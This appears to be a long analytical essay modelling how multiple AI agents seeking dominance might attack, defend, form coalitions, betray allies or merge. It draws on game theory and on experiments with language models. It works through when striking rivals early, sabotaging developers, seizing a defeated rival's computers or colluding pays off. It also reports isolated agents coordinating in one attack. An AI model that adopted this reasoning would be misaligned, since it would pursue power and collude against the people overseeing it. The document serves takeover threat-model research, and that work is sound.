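Every option gets worse as the number of agents grows, but attacking gets worse faster than defending, and with four or more agents, defending is the better choice. That threshold drops to three if the other agents attack 10% of the time and rises to five if they attack 90% of the time.

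The calculation treats the other agents' behaviour as fixed, although they presumably reason in the same way. If all of them defended, nobody would attack, and an agent could use its defensive resources for something else. But if they all stopped defending, an attack would be certain to succeed. So agents that reason alike can't settle into a state where everyone defends and nobody ever attacks. Some chance of attack has to remain, though it can be very small for each agent when there are many. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't calculate this chance.

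The result also depends on a defence that works against every attacker without using up more points for each one. If each rival's methods need a separate countermeasure that takes 5 points from the agent, defending against ten rivals leaves it with only 10. A leader that knows its position and gets 40 from a failed attack would then rather attack than defend, whatever the number of rivals. Similarly, a defence with an independent 10% chance of failing against each attacker survives attacks from ten rivals only 35% of the time.

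Agents may also know more about where they rank than they do in the model. Developers publish benchmark scores, and an agent that can break into rivals' systems might be able to examine their capabilities directly. Having more agents makes the ranking harder to work out if the gaps between them are smaller, but one agent could still have an obvious lead.

An agent can be more confident that it is ahead of the rivals it has found than that it has found them all. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) studies an agent that wants to survive for as long as possible, has located one other agent, and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. In one example, the other agent is certain to attack at every step after the first. Over three steps, an agent that strikes first lasts 2.63 steps on average, and one that neither strikes nor collaborates lasts 1.91. But an unseen agent might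 punish the striker or help an agent that held back, which could make striking the worse choice. Dam proves that striking is sure to remain the better choice only if the probability that at least one unseen agent acts is no more than 0.445. If each unseen agent independently acts with probability 0.05, twelve of them are enough to exceed this limit.

A limit below one half also applies to holding back, because an unseen agent might equally attack those who did nothing, so the argument does not simply favor restraint. Above the limit, the best choice depends on what the deciding agent believes the unseen agents would do, and it can't settle that by learning more about the agent it has located.

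Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend increasing positional uncertainty to discourage attacks. This advice depends on their assumption that agents don't bargain. If agents can make deals, not knowing one another's strength can make those deals fail. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects such failures between AI and people, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. The same uncertainty might therefore prevent some attacks and cause others.

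### The case for striking early

More rivals can also give an agent a reason to attack sooner. An agent that waits gets stronger, but new agents keep appearing, and each of them may eventually try to remove it.

Suppose an agent has to overcome human defences before it can dominate, and would succeed with probability P. The surviving agents then fight until one is left, each with the same chance of winning. With N agents, a particular agent's chance of becoming dominant is P / N. Waiting improves this chance only while P grows proportionally faster than N.

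The table compares two cases, both starting with a single agent and P at 1%. In the first, P doubles each year until it reaches 100%, while the number of agents grows by half each year. In the second, P grows by half each year and the number of agents doubles.

| Year of the attack | Strength grows faster than numbers | Numbers grow faster than strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.75% |
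| 3 | 2.4% | 0.42% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.18% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.10% |

In the first case, the agent should attack when P reaches 100%, between years 6 and 7, when its chance of dominance is about 6.8%. After that it can't get any stronger, and new rivals only reduce its chance. In the second case, its chance is never better than at the start, so it should attack at once, whether it starts at 1% or 0.1%. Oddly, this means the agents with the poorest prospects should attack soonest.

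Agents have a reason to rush when the number of rivals is growing, as when a field doubles from one agent to two and then to four. Even a field of twenty agents creates no urgency if its size stays constant.

An agent that grows too slowly can also try to slow the arrival of rivals. Suppose in the second case it sabotages other developers after a year. This halves its chance of success, from 0.75% to 0.375%, but cuts the growth in the number of agents from 100% a year to 20%. Its strength now grows faster than the number of agents, and its chance passes the original 1% in the sixth year. The agent gains less if the sabotage takes longer to organise, because more rivals will already exist by then.

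Fear of acting too late may also lead to worse decisions. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) analyses a game in which players can gather information before choosing between a risky action and a safe one. Players who want to act before their opponent need less confidence to take the risky action immediately, so those who start fairly optimistic learn less before they act. An agent that attacks early to pre-empt a rival might therefore know little about its rivals' defences.

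But the early-strike argument compares attacking now only with attacking later, and leaves out never attacking. With the earlier utilities of 100 for victory and 40 for failure, a strike with a 1% chance of success is worth 40.6, compared with 60 for being left in peace. Without a defence, striking is better only if the agent expects a probability above 0.32 of being disabled when it holds back. If failure means destruction, a strike is worth just 1, and that probability must be above 0.98. A reliable defence worth 55 is better than striking in both cases.

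The argument for attacking applies to agents whose goals can't coexist and that can't reliably protect themselves, while Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument applies to agents that can maintain a lasting defence. Both imply that more rivals make doing nothing more dangerous, but they differ on whether an agent can escape that danger without attacking.

### Two and three language models

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested how an extra player affects the behavior of language models. In each period of the game, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as any agent attacked. The instructions ranked the outcomes without giving them numbers. From best to worst, the outcomes were attacking while the others did nothing, peace, everyone attacking, and doing nothing while another agent attacked. The game lasted at most ten periods, but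 the agents were told only that the number of periods was unknown.

Chupilkin ran 80 games with two agents and 80 with three, using each of four models (OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Sonnet) for 20 two-agent games and 20 three-agent games. Chupilkin counts a game as war if at least one agent attacks, which happened in 65% of the two-agent games and 81.3% of the three-agent games.

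A third agent would make war more common even if every agent behaved as before, because one more agent could attack. If two independent agents produce war 65% of the time, each attacks with probability 1 − √0.35 ≈ 0.41. Three such agents would produce war with probability 1 − 0.59³ ≈ 0.79. On this calculation, almost all of the increase comes from the larger number of agents.

But it is a mistake for the calculation to pool the four models, because they behave very differently. If every agent attacked independently with probability 0.41, both agents would attack in about 13 of the 80 two-agent games, but both attacked in 27. GPT-5 attacked in nearly every game and Sonnet in none, so the attacks were concentrated in the games of the more aggressive models. If we instead assume that each agent attacked independently at its own model's rate, the expected number is 26, close to the actual 27.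 The next table repeats the calculation for each model separately.

| Model | War with two agents | War with three, from the count alone | War with three, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| All four | 65% | 71% | 81% |

The number of agents alone therefore explains about 6 of the 16 percentage points. The rest suggests that individual agents became more aggressive, as does the number of attackers. In the two-agent games, 79 of 160 agents (49%) attacked, compared with 149 of 240 (62%) in the three-agent games. At the two-agent rate, about 118 of the 240 would have attacked, which is 31 fewer. Sonnet had only six wars, so it accounts for at most 18 of those 31 extra attackers, and some of the other models must have attacked more often too.

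The evidence for Sonnet alone is weak. If its agents had been equally likely to attack in both kinds of game, all six wars would still have happened in the three-agent games about 5% of the time.

The reasons the models wrote before choosing changed in the same direction. Chupilkin classed 27.9% of them as precautionary or pre-emptive in the two-agent games and 34.4% in the three-agent games. Arguments for cooperating in a game of unknown length fell from 50.8% to 41.1%. These written reasons may not be what produced the choices.

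The agents in the experiment had no way to defend themselves, which may explain why the result seems to contradict the idea that more rivals discourage attacks. Attacking was their only protection against the worst outcome, and a third agent made that outcome more likely. This resembles the earlier calculation, in which an undefended agent with ten rivals would rather attack and fail than wait. The experiment supports the claim that more rivals make agents more fearful, but it can't show whether they would have chosen a defence if they had been offered one.

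War in this game also does not amount to dominance. No agent is disabled, and in 33 of the three-agent games all three attacked at once, an outcome ranked below peace in the instructions. The closest outcome to one agent prevailing is a game in which only one attacks. Adding a third agent produced more war but fewer of these games, 14 compared with 25 for two agents.

Small changes to the rules affected the frequency of war at least as much as adding a third agent did. When two agents could send each other public messages, war fell from 65% to 42.5% of games. When they knew the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. Chupilkin didn't combine either change with a third agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether messages would also reduce war in a larger group, or help some of its members act jointly against another.

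A comparison of two agents with three also can't show what happens with ten. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) covers groups of three to ten, but it measures how often models break public promises, not how often they attack. In one of its games, the Volunteer's Dilemma, the average lying rate across nine models stayed between 35% and 41%, with no trend as the group grew. These games offer the same kinds of opportunity to lie at every group size, whereas each extra agent in Chupilkin's game makes restraint riskier.

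*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) finds an effect of group size. It simulates many generations of users who give their AI agents either selfish or cooperative instructions, and the more successful instructions spread. Selfish instructions came to dominate in all the games tested with groups of 64, but cooperative instructions remained common in two of the games with groups of four. This is probably because a small group sometimes consisted entirely of cooperators and did much better than the rest. The effect depends on which agents people choose to copy, so a large population could become more aggressive even if no individual agent changed its behaviour when it met more rivals.

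## Coalitions against the strongest agent

With three or more agents, some can act together, so a leader that could beat any one rival may lose to several at once. For example, a leader with a force of 30 is stronger than each of three rivals with forces of 25, 20 and 15, but weaker than any two of them combined. Coalitions are therefore another reason to expect that more agents make dominance harder. But coalitions are unreliable, and they can also eliminate an agent that would otherwise have survived.

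### Why several agents might keep each other in check

The case for a lasting oligopoly, in which a handful of powerful AI agents persist, draws on multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*. In these games, more land supports more cities, which produce more soldiers, who can take more land. Against computer-controlled opponents, a player who gets ahead usually keeps pulling ahead until nothing can stop them. Human opponents anticipate this and ally against whoever is growing too strong. After many rounds, the players often end up in two blocs of almost equal strength.

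AI agents could be in a similar position. A head start of a few months might compound until one agent could overwhelm any other. But its rivals can foresee this, and they gain by uniting while they are still stronger together than the leader. If growth later slows for everyone, the leader's advantage stops compounding, and the agents could balance each other indefinitely.

The number of rivals needed to outweigh the leader depends on how fast agents grow stronger. Suppose every agent doubles its strength at the same rate, every rival is three months behind the leader, and a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths.

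| Time to double in strength | Leader's strength, as a multiple of one rival's | Rivals needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 3 |
| 1 month | 8 | 9 |
| Half a month | 64 | 65 |

Doubling the number of rivals offsets only one extra doubling by the leader. So two or three rivals are enough to contain a leader if growth is slow, but even dozens may not be enough if it is very fast.

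The rivals must also notice the threat and reach an agreement in time. Suppose the leader needs 10 days to attack, and each of its two rivals needs 4 days to build a defence but starts 7 days after the leader. Working alone, each rival would be safe on day 11, a day too late. If they split the work equally and exchanged the results, both would be safe on day 9. But if they first needed 3 days to find each other and agree, they would be safe only on day 12, later than if each had worked alone.

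The example assumes that the same defence works for both rivals and that each can trust what the other sends. It also assumes they know a leader exists, but they might not if the leader builds its weapons in secret.

### The three-way duel

Agents don't always need an agreement to act against the strongest of them. The standard illustration is the truel, a three-way duel like the one between MacKay's duellists. Futility Closet (2010) gives a version from David Silverman's puzzle book *Your Move* (1971). The weakest player hits with probability 1/3, the second with probability 2/3, and the strongest never misses. They take turns shooting in that order until only one is alive.

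The weakest player does best by deliberately missing. The second player then has to shoot at the best shot, who would otherwise kill them on the next turn. This succeeds two times in three, and the weakest player then has the first shot in a duel against the second. The weakest player wins that duel by hitting at once, or by hitting after both have missed once, and so on:

1/3 + (2/9) × 1/3 + (2/9)² × 1/3 + … = 3/7

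If the second player misses, the best shot kills them, and the weakest player has one chance to hit the best shot, with probability 1/3. The three chances of survival are therefore

weakest: 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63

second: 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63

best: 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63

The table compares this with the weakest player's other options for the first shot.

| Weakest player's first shot | Weakest survives | Second survives | Best shot survives |
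|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate miss | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| At the best shot | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| At the second player | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

If the best shooter faced only the second player, who shoots first, it would survive about 33% of the time. Adding the weakest player lowers this to about 22%, even though the weakest player does nothing to help the second player against the best shooter. The second player's chance of survival falls even more, from about 67% to 38%.

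Exactly one player survives whether the game starts with two players or three, so the chance of a unipolar outcome is 1 either way. Adding the third player only changes who is likely to win.

In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral (2006) review many versions of this game and note that the most accurate shooter may not have the best chance of survival, even if the players form no coalitions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that people could benefit from a similar effect. Even if most surviving AI agents were unfriendly, humanity might keep some influence as part of a coalition, as small states do.

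Weak players benefit only while the strong ones treat each other as the main threat. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* describes an equilibrium of a three-player duel in which the strongest player survives most often. The two stronger players don't shoot, so the weakest has to shoot at one of them, because the game ends and everyone gets nothing if all three pass in a row. This equilibrium requires the two stronger players to move before the weakest. Even then, the usual equilibrium, in which the two stronger players shoot at each other, also exists.

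That rule makes peace as bad as death, which seems wrong for AI agents that could pursue their goals alongside others. Suppose instead that sole survival is worth 1 to each player and peace is worth v, which is less than 1. With only the second player and the best shot, peace is impossible, because the best shot would rather shoot and get 1, and the second player knows this. With all three, if the best shot kills the second player, it must then survive a shot from the weakest, so it wins only two times in three. If v is above 2/3, the best shot prefers peace when the others have held their fire, and the others do better by not shooting. In this version, adding the weakest player can turn a guaranteed unipolar outcome into a multipolar one, because attacking one rival exposes the attacker to another.

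### Free riding and betrayal

The weakest player's deliberate miss is also free riding. Shooting at the strongest player would lower that player's chance of survival from 0.22 to 0.15, but the second player would get the benefit, so the weakest leaves the fighting to others. Rivals of a leading AI agent would have the same incentive whenever resisting it puts the resister at a disadvantage but protects them all.

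Suppose any one rival could stop the leader's attack, for instance by disabling the data centre where the leader is preparing it. Each rival gets 60 if somebody stops the attack and 0 if nobody does, and a rival that acts pays 10. This is called a volunteer's dilemma. If there are k identical rivals that can't communicate, and each does nothing with the same probability q, they are in equilibrium when acting and waiting are equally good:

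60 − 10 = 60 × (1 − q^(k − 1))

So q^(k − 1) = 1/6, and the chance that nobody acts is q^k.

| Number of rivals | Chance that a given rival acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

A single rival always defends itself, but with ten rivals the leader has a 0.14 chance of meeting no resistance. Adding rivals therefore helps the leader here, although the chance that nobody acts never rises above 1/6. This result depends on the rivals being identical and unable to communicate. If they can communicate, they can choose one to act and share the burden. If one rival has much more to lose than the rest, it may act anyway.

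Free riding is less tempting if the coalition only just outweighs the leader, because a member that stays out then brings about its own defeat along with the others'. But the leader can easily break such a coalition by persuading one member to stand aside. Suppose the leader has a force of 50 and three rivals have 20 each, for a combined force of 60. If one rival stands aside, the leader faces only 40. Under Lanchester's square law, it wins with √(50² − 40²) = 30 left, which is enough to defeat the bystander too. The leader might promise to spare the bystander, but it would gain by breaking the promise.

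If the leader starts with 44 instead, it has only about 18 left after beating the two allies, and the bystander's 20 are enough to defeat it. A rival may therefore stay out of a coalition, hoping that both sides will exhaust each other. The leader should then hesitate to attack, since the bystander would benefit from the fight. It could avoid this problem by attacking its rivals before they form a coalition.

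Allies also expect to become enemies once the leader is gone. Suppose two allies each have a 50% chance of final victory if both cooperate until then. If one betrays the other first, its chance is 51% and its victim's is 10%. If they betray each other at the same time, each has a 20% chance. Each ally is better off betraying whatever the other does, since 51 is more than 50 and 20 is more than 10, even though both would do better if both stayed loyal than if both betrayed.

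The gain from betraying a loyal ally is only one percentage point, so a small punishment would outweigh it. But only other agents are strong enough to impose that punishment, and they may want both allies destroyed. Uneven growth adds to the problem, because a slow-growing agent has a reason to turn on a faster-growing ally before falling too far behind. An agent might also report its allies' plans to people, which would win it some trust and remove competitors.

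None of this necessarily leads to dominance. If the other agents unite against any agent that comes close to winning, alliances might form and collapse many times without a winner. This can continue only if enough agents survive each round.

### Coalitions that must survive their own purges

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) analyzes which alliances can form when allies may later eliminate each other. The paper is about political struggles, such as those inside dictatorships, but its model is abstract enough to apply to AI agents.

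Each player has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else. A subgroup with more than half of that group's power can then eliminate the rest of the group, and so on. Players can't make binding promises. They want above all to survive, and after that to have as large a share of the survivors' power as possible.

A coalition is stable if no smaller group inside it could eliminate the others and then be stable itself. Players look ahead, so they refuse to join a coalition that would later eliminate them. If there are no ties in power, the model predicts a single outcome. If the whole population is stable, everyone survives. Otherwise, the survivors are the weakest stable coalition that holds more than half of the population's total power.

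For players of nearly equal power, the stable sizes can be worked out from the smallest upwards:

- A single player is stable because nobody is left to eliminate it.
- Two players are unstable, since the slightly stronger one has more than half of their power and eliminates the other.
- Three players are stable. Any two could eliminate the third, but the weaker of the two would be next, so it refuses.
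- Four, five and six players are all unstable, because three of them can hold more than half of the power and are stable afterwards.
- Seven players are stable, because eliminating anyone would take at least four, and groups of four, five or six are unstable.

The pattern continues with 15 and 31, so the stable sizes are the numbers of the form 2^m − 1. The next table shows what happens to populations of other sizes.

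| Nearly equal agents at the start | Agents that survive |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 3 |
| 7 to 14 | 7 |
| 15 to 30 | 15 |

Three agents can therefore coexist, but if a fourth arrives, three of the four eliminate the other. The victim may be one of the original three, even if the newcomer is too weak to threaten any of them alone. Suppose agents with powers of 5, 4 and 3 coexist. The agents with 4 and 3 could combine to eliminate the strongest, but the agent with 4 would then eliminate the agent with 3. If an agent with a power of 2 arrives, it can join them in a group that holds 9 of the 14 units of power. No member has more than half of those 9, so the three can trust each other enough to eliminate the strongest agent.

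The exact sizes deserve little weight, because they depend on tiny differences in power and on how large a majority is needed to eliminate others. If all players have exactly the same power, two can coexist, since neither has more than half. The stable sizes are then 1, 2, 4 and 8, and a group of three loses a member. If eliminating others takes more than two thirds of the power instead of a simple majority, as it might when defence is strong, nearly equal players are stable in groups of 1, 2, 4 and 7. In all these cases, adding an agent can make a stable group unstable.

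In the model, rivals unite against a leader only if none of them could then dominate the others. For example, rivals with powers of 5, 4 and 3 eliminate a leader with 10, because together they have 12 and none of them could dominate the other two afterwards. If the rivals have 6, 3 and 2 instead, they still outweigh the leader with a total of 11, but the one with 6 would have more than half of their combined power and would eliminate its two allies. Those two therefore refuse to join, and all four agents survive.

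These eliminations leave a single survivor only if one agent starts with more than half of all the power. A newcomer can therefore cause an agent's destruction, but not a unipolar outcome. A newcomer with its own power can even prevent a unipolar outcome by reducing a dominant agent's share to below half.

That reassuring result assumes that agents foresee every later purge. Two short-sighted agents might eliminate the third member of a stable trio, after which the stronger of them eliminates the other. The result also assumes that a defeated agent's power disappears, but an AI agent might seize its rival's computers. For example, suppose agents with powers of 25, 24 and 23 eliminate a fourth with 28. If the strongest of the three captures all 28, it has 53 and can eliminate both of its allies. Without the fourth agent, the three could have coexisted. Allies that expected this outcome would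 refuse to attack, so the danger is that they misjudge who will capture the defeated agent's power.

### AI agents compared with states

Coalitions form more easily in strategy games than they did in much of history. Players in a game can talk instantly and mostly care about winning, while many rulers communicated slowly and had concerns besides their relative power. AI agents would be closer to the players in how fast they communicate, and perhaps also in how well they understand that a leader gaining power threatens them all.

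AI agents might also be able to make agreements they can't break. This would remove the main obstacle in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, since allies that can't purge each other wouldn't need to worry about the size of their coalition. At the extreme, such an agreement could permanently merge several agents into one, reducing the number of independent agents.

Agents that want resources for their own sake, rather than more power than others, could also avoid the losses of fighting by dividing what is available in proportion to their strength. However, if each agent's goal requires control of everything, no division would satisfy any of them, and any alliance between them would be temporary.

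Other features of AI agents favour the leader. Large states and companies become harder to run as they grow, because their members pursue their own aims and spend much of their time coordinating. An AI agent whose parts share the same goals and exchange information directly might avoid most of these problems. It could then keep growing well past the size at which a human organisation would slow down, so its rivals couldn't count on it to stall by itself.

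Rivals might also find it harder to tell whom to unite against. States can roughly count each other's tanks and ships, but an AI agent could hide how capable it is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend positional uncertainty to discourage attacks, but it would also make it harder to organise a coalition against the leader.

Speed can help the leader as well as its rivals. Agents that can agree within minutes may also grow or attack within days, and a quick agreement doesn't help the rivals if the leader is already stronger than all of them combined.

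## What counts as an independent agent

The calculations so far take the number of agents, N, as given. One company may run millions of copies of a model, and a single task may involve dozens of them. Counting every running system as an agent would greatly exaggerate the number of rivals an attacker has to beat.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses an imaginary case to show why agents are hard to count. A person lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends a group of small open-weight models to examine the router. Months later the FBI calls, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The household was dealing with one agent or more than twenty, depending on how one counts.

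The paper is about legal liability, where a penalty only works if it falls on the system that caused the harm. It proposes sorting AI systems by their goals, because many systems may share one set of goals, while copies of one model may have conflicting ones. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI self, including the model's weights, a single running instance, all the instances together and the whole lineage of versions. Depending on which is used, the same company could have anywhere from one agent to millions.

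### Goals, control and weaknesses

Two agents have separate goals if one would lose something when the other gets its way. An agent seeking dominance doesn't need to defeat a system with exactly the same goals, and has no reason to fear an attack from it. The agent therefore has to defeat every other agent only if their goals are separate from its own, and more agents make defending more attractive only under the same condition.

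Two agents have separate control if neither can direct or switch off the other, and nobody else can direct or switch off both. An attacker must then divide its effort to act against each of them. Only agents that control their own resources can build a defence or add to the force against a leader.

Two agents have separate weaknesses if a method that disables one does not help disable the other. Separate weaknesses justify multiplying the leader's chances against each rival. The definition of an independent agent used so far covers goals and control but not weaknesses, so agents with identical weaknesses still count separately towards N.

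The table gives the most likely answers for several kinds of system.

| Systems | Goals | Resources and control | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model on one task | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Copies of one model working for different users | Partly separate | Mostly shared | Shared |
| Successive versions of one model | May differ | Mostly shared | Mostly shared |
| Different models from one developer | May differ | Mostly shared | Partly shared |
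| Models from different developers, trained on similar data | Usually separate | Separate | Partly shared |
| Models from different developers, run on the same cloud | Usually separate | Partly shared | Shared wherever they depend on the cloud provider |

Whether copies share a goal depends on what the goal is. If every copy wants as much computing power as possible to go into proving theorems, it makes no difference which copy brings this about. But if each copy wants to be in charge itself, every copy is a rival to the others. Instances that a developer tries to keep apart can also end up acting together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports a finding by the research organisation METR and Redwood Research that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages in July 2026 and about 700 of them joined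 one attack.

Successive versions of a model can also be rivals. If a developer changes the model's goals between versions, even by accident, the new version may do nothing to advance the old one's goals, which gives the old version a reason to act before its successor is ready. But as long as both run on the developer's computers, the developer can switch off either one, and the old version has no resources of its own to resist with. It becomes an independent agent only if it gains them.

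When agents share a cloud provider, an attacker has fewer targets to take over. Suppose ten agents have separate goals, but six rent computers from one provider, two rent from another and two own their data centres. An attacker that can take over a provider has four targets instead of ten. If it attacks them one at a time and each takes 5 days, it finishes in 20 days instead of 50. However, an agent with a backup elsewhere would survive the loss of its provider, and a provider with excellent security would protect all its tenants.

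Arbel and colleagues propose a legal arrangement, the "algorithmic corporation", in which AI systems that share control would also share goals. People would own the corporation, but AI systems would run it, and it could hold money and computing power in its own name. These systems would want to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since others might spend the resources on something else. Corporations that chose badly would eventually run out of money. If this worked, each corporation, rather than each running copy of an AI system, could be counted as one agent. But this outcome is a prediction from incentives, and it applies only while agents need the law to keep what they own.

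### Shared mistakes and shared flaws

AI models from different developers share some weaknesses, so the number of developers overstates how independent the models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. Random errors would have matched a third of the time, because each question had three wrong answers. Two closely related versions of Meta's Llama matched 97% of the time. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so agents may become more alike as developers improve them.

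Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turns such correlations into a number of independent models. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. If k models have errors with an average correlation of r, then

equivalent number of independent models = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise this above 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6. Using models from different companies hardly helped, since the average correlation was 0.39 between families and 0.44 within them. Panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges across three sets of questions.

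Other tasks give similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds that different small models' errors in rough numerical estimates correlate at 0.59, so thirty estimates from different models are worth only 1.65 independent ones. Errors in repeated estimates from one model correlate at 0.91, so thirty of those are worth about 1.1.

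Kohli's formula measures how much a group's average improves with size, but an agent seeking dominance needs every rival to fail at the same thing. In Kohli's data, the average model was wrong on 32% of the items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000. If their errors were independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item. Two independent models with the same error rate would both be wrong on about 105 items, and three on about 34. By this measure too, the nine models are equivalent to between two and three independent ones.

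Some models can succeed even when the ones that fail make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, but for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker that can try hundreds of methods may need to find only one flaw that all its rivals share.

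Making the same mistakes on tests doesn't mean that models are vulnerable to the same attacks. Research on inputs that make models break their safety rules is somewhat more relevant. *AnchorRep* (2026) finds that, within model families, an attack built for one model works more often on others that represent information similarly. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that attacks through ordinary inputs transfer between models because models trained on similar data respond to inputs in similar ways, while attacks on a model's internal representations usually don't transfer. Models from different developers therefore probably share some weaknesses but not others. Neither paper tests the servers, backups and networks that an attacker would also have to disable.

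A leader built like its rivals could test attacks on its own copies, but it would also tend to miss the same flaws they miss. It would do best if its rivals were similar to one another but it searched for flaws differently than they do.

### Allowing for unequal size

N also treats a giant and a dwarf alike. One correction uses each agent's share of the total resources, such as computing power. If agent i has share sᵢ, then

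effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²)

Systems under common direction count as one agent with their combined share. The effective number of agents is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Five equal agents have an effective number of 1 / (5 × 0.2²) = 5. If one agent has 60% and four have 10% each, the effective number is 1 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 2.5. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is.

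You can't always tell from the effective number whether one agent is stronger than all the others together. Three agents with shares of 48%, 39% and 13% also have an effective number of 2.5, but the largest of them doesn't outweigh its rivals combined, as an agent with 60% does. In the war model with equally effective forces, the agent with 60% would be dominant, while the three agents would be in a stalemate.

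The effective number also gives little weight to small agents. If one of the four agents with 10% splits into ten independent agents with 1% each, N rises from 5 to 14 and the leader has thirteen rivals to defeat instead of four, but the effective number rises only from 2.5 to 2.6.

Shares of resources also do not measure agents' goals, weaknesses or timing. An agent with 10% of the resources and a finished defence counts the same as an agent with 10% that is still in its takeoff. The effective number cannot replace Kohli's figure of 2.2, which would be the same even if one of the nine models had nearly all the computing power.

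### Cooperation without an agreement

Agents with separate goals and control may still behave like a bloc. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had language models set prices for four competing firms over 200 periods. Each model had instructions to maximise its own firm's profit, and the models couldn't communicate. When the same model ran all four firms, the firms earned 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made with Claude, 72% with Gemini, 24% with DeepSeek and none with GPT. On average, mixing models made no significant difference, although markets with one firm per model were less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee used each company's cheapest model with little or no reasoning, so stronger models may behave differently.

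In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of firms, using agents based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two firms, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. When a language model faced a much simpler learning algorithm, prices were only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. A difference in size between two language models had almost no effect.

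The firms in these experiments were still separate agents, because each could gain by undercutting the others. They cooperated by not doing so. In a contest for dominance, the equivalent would be agents not attacking one another, which favours a multipolar outcome. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that such restraint may be harder to maintain among five agents than among three, though Lee's four-firm markets suggest that it depends at least as much on which models are involved as on how many. The comparison with war is also loose, because a firm that loses sales to a rival can respond in the next period, but a disabled agent can't.

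### Binding agreements and mergers

Agents could go further and become a single actor. Suppose two agents, A and B, compete for 100 units of resources, and a war between them would destroy 20. A would win with probability 0.6, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to A and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to B. Any division that gives A between 48 and 68 units is better for both than fighting. They might agree on 58 for A and 42 for B, build a common successor that gives their goals those weights, hand everything over to it and shut themselves down. Unlike a temporary alliance, this leaves no partners who could betray each other.

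If every agent joins the merger, a multipolar start ends with only one actor. The resulting structure is unipolar, but it doesn't meet the definition of a unipolar outcome because no agent has subdued the others. The difference could matter to people, because a merged agent would give some weight to the goals of any friendly agent that joined, depending on how strong that agent was at the time.

If only some agents merge, the result can be dominance in the ordinary sense. If three of five equal agents merge, the new agent has 60% of the resources, and the effective number of agents falls from 5 to about 2.3. The merged agent might then subdue the remaining two.

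The two reasons Fearon gives for why rational opponents fight also make mergers harder. One is private information. If A and B each believe that they would win with probability 0.7, each expects 0.7 × 80 = 56 units from a war. Together they expect 112, so no division of 100 satisfies both. They could compare evidence, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, and honest evidence might reveal a weakness that the other could exploit.

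The other obstacle is being unable to commit to an agreement. Suppose A and B accept the division of 58 and 42 but remain separate, and A then grows until it would win a war with probability 0.9. Fighting is then worth 72 to A, so it has a reason to break the agreement. If B expects this, it may prefer to fight at once, when war is worth 32 to B, rather than later, when war is worth 8.

A government can't prove what it will do in ten years, but an AI agent might overcome this second obstacle by letting others inspect its code, or by rewriting its own goals so that it no longer wants to break the agreement. If a common successor replaces both agents, A's growth is no longer a threat because A no longer exists.

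This requires a lot of verification. Each agent must confirm that the successor has the agreed goals, which human developers can't yet do reliably for their own models. It must also confirm that the other agent has kept no hidden copy of itself. Handing over resources in small steps limits how much either agent can lose at each step if the other cheats, but it doesn't reveal hidden copies. Courts could enforce contracts between the algorithmic corporations that Arbel and colleagues describe, but only while the state is stronger than the agents that signed them.

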